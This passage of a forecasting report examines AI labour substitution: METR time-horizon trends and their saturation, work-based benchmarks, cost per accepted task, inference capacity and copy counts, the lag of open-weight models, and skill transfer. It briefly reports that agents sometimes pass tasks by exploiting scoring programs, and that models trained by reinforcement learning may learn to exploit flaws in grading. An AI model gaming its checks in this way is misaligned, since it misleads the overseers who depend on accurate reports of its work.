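| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
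| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Added to the chart in May 2026 | At least 16 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

The horizon's estimated growth rate depends on the trend's start date. METR (2026) gives three doubling times in its notes on the January release. The last two columns extend each trend from Opus 4.6 to a working month (167 hours) and a working year (2,000 hours).

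| Start of trend | Doubling time | Growth per year | One working month | One working year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | February 2028 | January 2030 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | January 2027 | November 2027 |

Other published rates fall between these. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January release, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It forecasts slower growth once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizable share of compute spending, which could happen in 2026 or 2027.

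The choice of tasks also affects the measured growth rate. Using its previous suite of 170 tasks, METR estimated that time horizons had doubled every 165 days since 2023. The new suite lowered the time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent, which made the trend steeper.

The difficulty of a task for AI doesn't rise evenly with the time it takes a human. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for them. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Leading models moved through this easier range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so trends that start in 2023 or 2024 probably exaggerate the pace of progress.

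The later gains still look fast. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, the horizon rose about twelvefold in just under a year, doubling roughly every three months. If the horizon for Opus 4.6 is instead 7 hours 38 minutes, one of METR's adjusted estimates, the doubling time is about four months.

Critics have also questioned METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR relies on a very small and biased sample of its peers. METR describes the people it pays as professionals with about five years' experience on average, most of whom attended leading universities. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested how errors in the human times would affect the results. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the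 doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The trend could still be distorted if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people.

### A suite that became too easy

A test saturates when the best systems pass so much of it that their scores no longer show which is better. METR can put an upper limit on a model's time horizon only if the model fails enough tasks, and Opus 4.6 failed too few. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's David Rein on the result: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR now warns that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable on this set of tasks.

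Near that ceiling, small choices in the analysis have large effects. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting (METR, 2026). The program had penalized steep curves, which flattened all the curves and raised the 50 percent horizons of the strongest models. Removing the penalty lowered recent values by up to 20 percent. The table above gives the uncorrected values for every model up to Opus 4.5.

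In the same post, METR tried other reasonable analysis choices for Opus 4.6. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public cut the model's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR also tried counting every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as a success. This improved the model's record but lowered its horizon to nine hours, because the curve no longer had to be shallow to fit a few failures on very easy tasks.

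A model's measured success rate also depends on how METR counts cheating. Agents sometimes pass a task by exploiting the scoring program, and METR's reviewers look for such runs. Suppose a model passes six runs out of ten on a long task, three of them by cheating. Its success rate is 60 percent if those three runs count as passes, 30 percent if they count as failures, and 43 percent if METR excludes them. METR's June 2026 estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended so much on this choice that METR did not consider the estimate robust.

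Saturation can also arrive sooner than experts expect. On 14 January 2026, before joining METR, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. She writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours within weeks and that her forecast was much too conservative.

METR has since changed its tests. Its September review of Claude Opus 5.5 used five difficult tasks, including a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model quickly (METR, 2026). On 20 November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks and finds that some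 capabilities are still improving exponentially. Forecasters should start a new series with these tasks rather than extend the old one, since even the smaller change of January 2026 altered the trend.

Measuring how long people take on longer tasks is expensive. METR's January suite has 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. Timing three people on a task that takes one working month would use 500 hours of skilled labour, so the time horizons that matter most for replacing jobs will probably be based on estimates.

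### From an even chance to reliable work

Few employers would accept a worker who fails half the time. The fitted curve can suggest what happens at higher success rates. Take a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours for Mythos Preview and an 80 percent horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. The formula then gives

β = ln 4 / ln(16/3.1) ≈ 0.84

and a 95 percent horizon of 16 × (1/19)^(1/0.84), or about half an hour. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives the 80 percent horizon as four hours, which raises the 95 percent value to about 50 minutes.

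*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a different curve, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task. The agent's chance of success then halves with every additional 16 hours of task length.

| Success rate | Logistic curve, 3 h 06 min at 80% | Logistic curve, 4 h at 80% | Half-life curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 h | 16 h | 16 h |
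| 80% | 3 h 06 min | 4 h | 5 h 09 min |
| 95% | 29 min | 51 min | 71 min |
| 99% | 4 min | 10 min | 14 min |

These values are only illustrative. The 16 hours is a lower bound, and if the true 50 percent horizon were 30 hours while the 80 percent horizon stayed at 3 hours 6 minutes, the wider gap between them would imply a 95 percent horizon of only 15 minutes. The logistic curve also predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but real systems still occasionally fail them. METR declines to publish a 99 percent horizon because measuring one would require many more short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

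A system's success rate across many tasks also differs from its reliability when it repeats one task. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An owner who could identify the tasks it always completes could use it reliably on work well beyond its 95 percent horizon. If tasks can't be sorted in advance, a system that does sixteen half-hour tasks a day, each with a 95 percent chance of success, would complete all of them on only 44 percent of days, assuming failures were independent.

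### Tests built from paid work

METR's older tasks are self-contained exercises that a program can score. OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, uses assignments that professionals based on their own work. The Remote Labor Index, released a month later by Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, uses projects that freelancers had completed for pay.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
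| Work tested | 1,320 assignments from 44 occupations | 240 freelance projects |
| Average time for a person | About 7 hours | About 29 hours |
| Who judges | Professionals in the same occupation, who aren't told which work is the AI's | Human evaluators, who compare it with the freelancer's work |
| What counts as success | The AI's work is as good as a professional's, or better | A reasonable client would accept the work |
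| Best score at launch | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |

Both tests compared AI with paid professionals within weeks of each other, but the GDPval score was 19 times the Remote Labor Index score. The projects in the Remote Labor Index are longer, and many require video, 3D models or architectural drawings, which agents handled badly in 2025. They also fail if any important part is missing or a file won't open. GDPval supplies the brief and the source files, and its judges only choose which of two pieces of work they prefer. Judges might prefer an AI's report in half of all comparisons even if one in ten contained an error that would get the client sued.

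OpenAI's reported GDPval scores rose from 70.9 percent for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 to 83 percent for GPT-5.4 in March 2026, which left little room for further gains. OpenAI has since built GDPval v2, with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports the company's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 6.2 percentage points higher on v2 than GPT-6 Astra. The gain alone doesn't show how much of the work is good enough to use, and OpenAI is testing its own product. The Remote Labor Index has independent judges and a stricter standard, but its launch score predates Claude Opus 4.5 and every later model, so that score is only a starting point for tracking progress.

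A newer test suggests that a gap remains between doing well on benchmarks and doing a job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. One small research organisation can't represent the whole economy, but the result is recent and the judges knew what the work was for.

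One of the results IBTimes UK reports does measure consistency. According to OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 percent of the questions in a test about real spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five independent attempts. Its average accuracy per attempt could be anywhere from 62.5 percent, if it always got the same questions right and the rest wrong, to 91 percent, if every question were equally hard. An employer would need to know which case is closer to the truth.

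### Success rates inside AI companies

AI companies have also begun to publish how often their agents complete tasks set by their own staff. According to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the success rate of OpenAI's agents on tasks of two to four hours roughly doubled after March. METR's formula can convert OpenAI's figures into rough time horizons. The bottom two rows assume typical task lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of the two ranges.

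| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50 percent horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80 percent horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On this calculation, the 50 percent horizon doubled in about five months, while the 80 percent horizon hardly moved. This curve fits any two points exactly, and the 80 percent values lie far outside the range of the data, so they could easily be wrong. Naam's more careful analysis gives a similar result. He estimates an 80 percent horizon of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

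Naam concludes that charts based on METR's tasks badly misrepresent real work. At 80 percent success, the time horizons those charts imply are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a task, while an expert who knows the project might finish it up to ten times faster. OpenAI also warns that its staff, who choose what to delegate, may have changed the mix of tasks as the agents improved. If they now delegate harder work, OpenAI's figures understate the agents' progress.

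The exact size of the gap is uncertain, but a forecaster can still use it to estimate when real work might catch up. A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If the time horizon on real work doubled every four months, as on the benchmark, it would reach today's benchmark level in about 20 months. If the 80 percent horizon on real work kept growing as slowly as in the table above, reaching that level would take many years.

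### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks in a single score. Epoch AI estimates a capability C for each model and a difficulty D for each benchmark, so that the model's expected score on the benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where α describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through models that took both, and when an easy benchmark saturates, harder ones extend the scale.

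Epoch estimates that frontier models have gained 14 points a year on its index since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian-language article. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80 percent horizon. By that rule, the two rates imply doublings every 4.3 and 3.7 months, close to the four months given in many accounts of METR's chart. This match is only partly independent support for the four-month figure, because the rule was fitted to METR's results.

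The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models had gained points 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Naam notes that Anthropic was also catching up with its competitors during much of that period, so the figure shouldn't be read as the speed of the whole field.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects to inferring rates of progress from any such index. Unlike degrees Celsius, ECI points have not been shown to be the same size across the scale, so five points may mean a different improvement at 130 than at 160. The objection is right, and it rules out firm claims that AI in general is speeding up or slowing down. Forecasters can still look at what systems with a given score have been able to do, which doesn't require equal units. In Hong's test, for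 example, the two models with the highest ECI scores were among those that fell short of Epoch's standard for employees.

The index also has the weaknesses of its benchmarks. Epoch AI found that recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning is easiest to use because software can check answers automatically. Progress in law, management or design may not have sped up as much.

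### What the tests leave out

Most jobs depend on what people learn by doing them. METR compares its two-hour tasks with what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours, because neither the people nor the agents know the project beforehand. An agent can read a company's files before it starts, which replaces some of that experience. But none of the tests above measures whether an agent does its hundredth task for a client better than its first. Researchers could measure this by giving an agent and a new employee the same sequence of tasks and feedback for several months.

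Goals are often unclear as well, and METR's November update is the best available test of that weakness. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two kinds of task, chosen for their relevance to AI research, but the results support the view that models' judgement lags behind their coding.

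METR acknowledged in its original paper that none of its tasks involved other agents and that mistakes carried heavy penalties in very few of them. In real offices, colleagues disagree and clients change their minds. The tasks inside OpenAI and Google are closer to this, and the shorter horizons there are consistent with the idea that these conditions make work harder. The comparison can't separate the effects of coordination, unclear instructions and unfamiliar code.

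METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated time horizons in areas outside software, including self-driving and operating a computer through its screen. METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizon lengths, and expects horizons across all paid work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Progress has begun in physical work too. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's claim that Claude Fable 5.2 beat most purpose-built robot controllers on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot. This is weak evidence about a plumber's or a nurse's work, because a simulation leaves out worn parts, unexpected objects and the risk of injuring bystanders.

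### The most useful signals

The best early signal would be a system's 95 percent horizon, the length of job, measured in human working time, that it can complete 95 percent of the time, tested on real jobs its developers have never seen. An independent organisation would collect recent jobs from many employers, record how long the usual staff took, and keep the jobs private until after the test. A system that completed 59 randomly chosen jobs of a given length without a failure would have shown at least 95 percent reliability with 95 percent confidence. Showing 99 percent reliability would take 299 jobs. The organisation should report results separately for each occupation, because an average could hide an occupation in which the system already works reliably.

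The share of whole projects that clients accept would be stronger evidence, but it would come later. Clients should judge the work without knowing who did it, and some projects should go to people, because clients reject human work too. If clients accepted 60 percent of the AI's projects and 80 percent of the freelancers', the AI's acceptance rate would be three quarters of the human rate. The count should exclude projects that a person repaired before delivery. The number of revisions and the length of each project should be reported too, since a system might do well on logos and still fail at designing buildings.

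## The price of AI work and the number of copies that can run

Copying a trained AI model is nearly free, but every running copy needs a share of a chip's time and memory. Once a system is good enough to employ, its running cost and the supply of chips determine how many copies can work.

### What a running copy uses

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. To produce a token, a chip reads the model's parameters from memory and does arithmetic with them. Many agents can share one loaded set of parameters because the chip can process a token for each of them in the same pass. But each agent also needs memory for its own KV cache, which stores the results of processing everything the agent has read so far.

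Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that more than 85 percent of agents' tokens on OpenRouter, a platform that passes requests to many models, come from cached prompts. Rereading cached text takes little arithmetic, but the text has to stay in memory, so a chip can run out of memory before it reaches its processing limit.

In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026), Epoch AI's Jason Li therefore rates chips by memory and communication between chips as well as by arithmetic. The resulting Inference Performance Index (inference means running a trained model) estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each one has 262,000 tokens in its cache and adds about 1,000 new ones, according to the Russian-language article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). On this measure, Nvidia's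 GB300 has eight times the capacity of the older H200, a much larger gap than in peak arithmetic speed. When Epoch AI checked the index against a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 produced only about half of the predicted output.

### Price per token, per benchmark score and per task

The price per token is the easiest to find because providers publish it. For a model at the level of GPT-3.5, it fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, according to Stanford University figures in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. In an early study, Epoch AI found that the price of matching a benchmark score was falling 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. But that study compared prices per token, and one model may need many more tokens than another to answer the same question.

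Luke Emberson and David Roodman's September 2026 report for Epoch AI corrects for this by counting the tokens each model uses. Their main result, given in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, is that the cost of a fixed level of performance has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. The estimate covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* gives an example from GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level multiple-choice science questions. OpenAI's o3 answered 81 percent of them correctly at an average cost of $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question.

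Costs fall by an average of 66 percent a quarter when a model first reaches a new level, but by only 32 percent a quarter two years later. Over a full year, those rates would cut costs by factors of about 75 and 5. Emberson and Roodman suggest that the first developer to reach a level can charge extra until competitors catch up, but they don't test this.

The method also assumes that customers always switch to the cheapest model that can reach the required score. Real customers switch less often, so they save less. Developers may also train models specifically for these tests, in which case the cost of useful work has fallen more slowly than the measured price. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* adds that values before 2023 are extrapolations, so the often-quoted comparison with decades of progress in batteries and DNA sequencing uses only about three years of AI price data.

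*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a fixed level of benchmark performance falls more slowly, by 5-fold to 10-fold a year. After removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, it attributes about 3-fold a year to better algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a 90 percent interval of 1.5 to 6.8 for that figure, and explains that some of the remaining decline comes from spending more on training. Developers can reduce the computing needed to run a model to a tenth by using 10 to 100 times as much to train it.

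In terms of the first section's formula, developers accept a higher one-off cost F to get a lower hourly cost r. If F rose from $100 million to $1 billion and r fell from $10 to $1, the developer would recover the extra spending after 100 million hours of work, or a year of work by 50,000 copies. A large market for copies therefore gives developers a reason to make each copy cheaper to run.

Gundlach and colleagues also found that the price of running the best available models on benchmarks was rising 3-fold to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and did more reasoning. This price can rise while the price of a given level of quality falls. If the best model today costs $10 a question, the same quality might cost $1 or $2 next year, while next year's best model costs $30 or more. The talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* makes the same point about reasoning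 models, which often become more accurate as users spend more on running them.

The cost of a task can therefore rise while tokens get cheaper. Suppose an agent uses 500,000 tokens on a task at $10 per million, so the task costs $5. A year later the price is $2 per million, but a newer agent uses 5 million tokens to plan, test and correct its work. The task now costs $10. The buyer may still be better off if the newer agent succeeds much more often.

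Average token prices can also mislead because they depend on the mix of tokens an agent uses. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the cost of coding agents at Kimi K3's list prices. At the model's lowest thinking setting, cached text makes up 90 percent of the tokens and 27 percent of the cost, while the model's output makes up 3.6 percent of the tokens and 54 percent of the cost. An output token therefore costs about 50 times as much as a cached one. If agents reread more cached text, the average price per token falls even though list prices stay the same and the job costs slightly more.

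Clearer instructions can also substitute for extra tokens. On one of the five programming tasks in that study, agents that received only the original bug report succeeded 47 percent of the time at the lowest setting and 99 percent at higher ones. With instructions rewritten in ten different, more structured versions, they succeeded 99.6 percent of the time on average. The cost of the task should include the time someone spends writing those instructions.

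*The Price of Intelligence* (2026), a price index published in August, tries to measure the price per completed task directly. It multiplies each model's posted price by the number of output tokens the model uses on a fixed set of tests, then adjusts statistically for differences in quality. From April 2025, the estimated annual change is +0.31, but the interval runs from −0.61 to +1.45, so the price may have risen or fallen.

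The index calculates price changes within a moving window of months and has no values until the first window is full, so a longer window starts the series later. This matters a lot with only 16 months of data. The token counts are a bigger problem, because two thirds of the observations use a count from a later date. The index therefore partly misses changes in the number of tokens models use, which is what distinguishes the price of a task from the price of a token.

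### Cost per accepted task

None of these prices includes the people who check the work. The cost per accepted task does:

cost per accepted task = (run cost + checking cost) / success rate

The formula assumes that checking catches every failure and that the owner keeps trying until an attempt succeeds. At a 50 percent success rate, the owner pays for two attempts on average.

The example is a task that would take a person four hours at $60 an hour, or $240. The last column below shows the cost if the owner makes only one attempt with AI and pays a person $240 to do the task whenever that attempt fails.

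| Run cost | Checking cost | Success rate | Cost with repeated attempts | Cost if a person redoes failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $30 | 50% | $70 | $155 |
| $5 | $120 | 50% | $250 | $245 |
| $0 | $120 | 50% | $240 | $240 |
| $5 | $120 | 80% | $156 | $173 |

The last column is often more realistic. As the previous section described, GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of one group of tasks, and paying for more attempts at those would be a waste. The break-even point is the same either way. The AI saves money only if

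run cost + checking cost < success rate × human cost

At a 50 percent success rate, the run and the check together must cost less than $120. If the run costs $5, a person can spend almost two hours on the check before the saving disappears.

Cheaper tokens make little difference. A 13-fold fall in the run cost, from $5 to 38 cents, lowers the first result from $70 to $61 and the second from $250 to $241. Raising the success rate from 50 to 80 percent saves $94 in the second case. Once the run costs much less than the check, success rates and checking time are better guides than the run cost to whether employers will use the copies. The run cost still matters for long jobs on the newest models, where a single attempt can be expensive.

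Checkers also miss some failures. Suppose those in the $70 case catch 90 percent of them, and each one they miss costs the client $2,000. Of every 100 attempts, 50 are good, and the checkers also accept five of the 50 failures. One in eleven accepted pieces of work is then faulty, which adds $182 to the average cost of an accepted piece and brings the total to about $245. That is more than a person would cost, if the person made no such mistakes. People will therefore probably keep doing work with expensive hidden errors for longer than work in which mistakes are easy to see, such as writing a program that either runs or doesn't.

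### Estimating the number of copies

The number of agents that can run at once is

N = C × s / c

where C is the total inference capacity, s the share of it available to working agents, and c the capacity that each agent uses. To express N as full-time workers, multiply it by 4.2, because a week has 168 hours and a full-time job takes about 40, and then by the agent's speed relative to a person.

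*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many AI agents could run at once, counting each continuously running session of a model as one agent. Li and Bye consider memory the bottleneck in making AI chips, so they calculate how many GB300-equivalent chips could be made with the high-bandwidth memory projected to ship from 2025 to 2027. They then multiply by the number of agents per chip. According to Epoch AI, the hardware could run 33 to 171 million agents at once using leading models.

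| Estimate | Hardware | Copies at once | Full-time workers, by hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Bye, leading models | Memory shipped 2025–2027 | 33–171 million | 140–700 million |
| Li and Bye, DeepSeek V4 Pro | The same | 1.9 billion | 8 billion |
| The first row with 20% of the hardware | A fifth of the same | 7–34 million | 28–144 million |

The first two rows give all the hardware to agents, but developers also need chips for training and research. The third row sets s, the share of hardware that runs agents, at 20 percent, and shows how much this share matters. Li and Bye estimate that agents running on the same 20 percent would earn $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year at current prices. If leading developers' revenues keep growing fivefold a year, they will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Prices may therefore fall a long way, or many of the chips may be used for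 something else.

These numbers measure hours rather than useful work. None of the models in Epoch AI's November test met its standard for employees, so 140 million is not an estimate of how many people AI could replace. Multiplying by the acceptance rate would give a better measure of useful work, but only for tasks that the agents can do at all.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which also adjusts for speed, projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6 percent of its computing power. By the conversion above, these copies would work as many hours as 210 million full-time workers. However, the 50-fold speed applies only to thinking, so an agent gains little from it while waiting for a laboratory experiment or a client's reply.

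Estimates based on the human brain are far lower. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI could deploy about 7 million digital workers. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by the 10^15 operations a second that a human brain may need would have given only about 100,000. Current models evidently need much less computing power than this brain estimate for the work they can do, so forecasters should use measurements of real models where they exist.

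A common rule of thumb gives a rough number for the copies that a computing stock built for training can run. Training a model with P parameters on D tokens takes about 6PD operations, and running it takes about 2P operations per token. If training lasted T seconds, the same machines could process

6PD / (2P × T) = 3D / T

tokens a second. The size of the model cancels out, because a larger model is more expensive both to train and to run. With 30 trillion training tokens and 100 days of training, the answer is about 10 million tokens a second, enough for 200,000 agents that each process 50 new tokens a second. Running a model uses a chip's arithmetic less efficiently than training does, mainly because of the memory limits described above. Even at a tenth of the efficiency, the machines could run 20,000 agents on the day training ended.

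OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing in 2025, according to Epoch AI. A developer with a system worth employing could try to rent much of the rest, which would make the overshoot even larger.

### Chips, memory and electricity

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares all the chips sold up to the second quarter of 2026 with those sold up to a year earlier, and finds that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold while capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew only 2.6-fold. Most of the difference comes from Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which supply about 73 percent of the capacity for agents and 50 percent of the peak arithmetic.

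If better algorithms also cut the computing needed for a task by two-thirds each year, the number of tasks the world's chips could do at a fixed quality would have grown about 14-fold. At the highest quality available, the number would have grown more slowly, because the newest models tend to use more computing per task.

Growth in inference capacity will probably slow. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* reports that moving from the H200 to the GB300 raised capacity per chip eightfold, while the next step, to Nvidia's VR200, should raise it only about 2.2-fold. But other suppliers are expanding quickly. The total computing power of the TPUs, Google-designed AI chips, that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

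Memory looks like the tightest limit for the next few years. Maruccia, in *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand*, cites analysts who expect supply to cover about 60 percent of the demand for high-bandwidth memory by the end of 2027. The chairman of SK Group, whose subsidiary SK Hynix makes more than half of this memory, expects the shortage to last through 2030. Engineers can ease the shortage by compressing the KV cache or building models that need a smaller one, so a sudden rise in the number of agents per gigabyte of memory would be worth noticing.

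The supply of electricity limits the number of copies more than its price does. In January 2026 the world's AI chips had the computing power of more than 15 million H100s and needed over 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, the roughly 670 watts for each H100-equivalent cost about 7 cents an hour, compared with $2 an hour to rent an H100.

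A data centre can't open without a power supply. Epoch AI finds that companies take about two years to build a one-gigawatt data centre, so forecasters who monitor construction sites get roughly that much notice of new capacity. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models and hardware, has a benchmark that helps estimate how many copies a given amount of power can run. It replays recorded coding jobs and counts how many agents a system can support per megawatt while each one still responds quickly enough. If a system supported 1,000 agents per megawatt, a one-gigawatt site could run a million.

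### Copying without the developer's permission

The developer of a closed model keeps the parameter file private and sells access to the model. The developer can raise the price, refuse certain kinds of work or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file, and anyone with suitable hardware can run as many copies as the hardware allows. Users can rent the chips instead of buying them. Tom's Hardware describes a call-centre consultancy that tested DeepSeek's model on rented H200 chips.

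The open-weight lag is the time between the first closed model to reach a given capability and the first open-weight model to match it. If a closed model first prepared acceptable tax returns in March and an open-weight model did so the following January, the lag would be ten months. During those ten months, one company could limit the supply of the work. Afterwards, people could run copies of the open-weight model to do the same job even if that company refused to sell, and it could not recall files they had already downloaded.

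An average of completed lags is biased towards short ones. Suppose open-weight models matched two capabilities after six and eight months but haven't matched a third after 15. The completed lags average seven months, but the average of all three must be at least 9.7. Forecasters should include the unfinished cases as lower bounds.

The lag between closed and open-weight models can also look shorter than it is if developers train open-weight models for well-known tests. Testing on private tasks partly corrects for this. A published model may also need more memory than most buyers can afford, or have a licence that forbids some commercial uses. It makes sense to record both the date when an open-weight model first matches the closed model's quality and the date when one first does the work for less than a person would charge.

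A short lag could affect both the number of copies and who controls them. In Li and Bye's estimates, hardware that runs one agent on a leading model could run between 11 and 58 agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro. That model can't replace the leading ones on the hardest work, but if a similarly efficient model matched them on a particular job, the number of copies available for that job could rise more than tenfold without any new chips. However, the lag depends on a few companies continuing to publish their models, and it could grow suddenly if they stopped.

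### Collecting the data

Cost per accepted task, at a fixed quality, is the best measure of when copies become worth employing. Whoever runs the private test of real jobs proposed in the previous section could collect it by giving the same jobs to paid freelancers and the cheapest capable system every quarter. They should publish the run cost, the minutes of checking and the success rate separately, because these can change for different reasons. Planting known errors in some of the work would show how many the checkers miss. Running the best open-weight models on the same jobs would measure their lag at little extra cost.

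Inference capacity should be tracked separately, because cheap copies can't replace many workers if there aren't enough chips to run them. The most useful measure would be the number of agents that can run at a fixed context length and response speed, based on measured output instead of chip specifications. The series should also record how much of that capacity is used for paid work. Chips reserved for training could move to paid work much faster than anyone could build new ones, so a forecaster who tracked only the agents already working would underestimate how quickly their number could grow.

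## Transferring a person's skills into software and robots

Even if an employer has enough chips to run thousands of agents, a general model may lack the skill of its best staff. Skill transfer means trying to put that skill into software or a robot. Its cost depends on how much of an expert's time each new job takes, and its value depends on how well the copy handles cases missing from the expert's records.

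### Four ways to transfer a skill

| Method | Input | Training step | Output | Can it capture tacit skill? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Recordings of situations and the expert's actions | Make the expert's actions more likely | A trained model | Yes, if the recordings include what the expert was reacting to |
| Graded practice | Tasks and a way to score attempts | Make high-scoring actions more likely | A trained model | Yes, if the grader can recognise it |
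| Distillation | Another model's outputs | Match those outputs | A second, often cheaper model | Only what the first model already has |
| Skill and memory files | Written procedures, examples and notes | None, because the agent reads the file when it needs it | A text file | Very little |

A tacit skill is something a person can do but can't fully explain. A mechanic may hear that an engine is failing but be unable to describe the sound.

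Imitation could transfer the mechanic's skill if the recordings include the sound as well as her repairs. Training adjusts the model to maximise the sum of log π(a|s) over the recordings, where π(a|s) is the probability that the model assigns to the expert's action a in situation s. But a small mistake can lead the copy into a situation that no recording covers. If the copy has a 1 percent chance of such a mistake at each step, it has a 37 percent chance of completing 100 steps without one. The expert can watch the copy and correct it, which shows it how to recover but takes more of her time.

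In reinforcement learning, a model practices a task and receives grades for its attempts. The expert can supply the grades, for example by choosing the better of two drafts, without explaining her choice. Each choice gives at most one bit of information, so she may have to make thousands. Where software can check the results, as in much of programming, practice needs little expert time. The model may even become better than the expert, or it may learn to exploit flaws in the scoring.

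Distillation trains a second model on examples from a first, so it needs no expert time. It can make a skill cheaper to run, but someone still has to get the skill into the first model. People also use the word loosely for copying workers. *COLLEAGUE.SKILL* (2026) calls its method "expert knowledge distillation", although the method produces a package of files for an agent to load.

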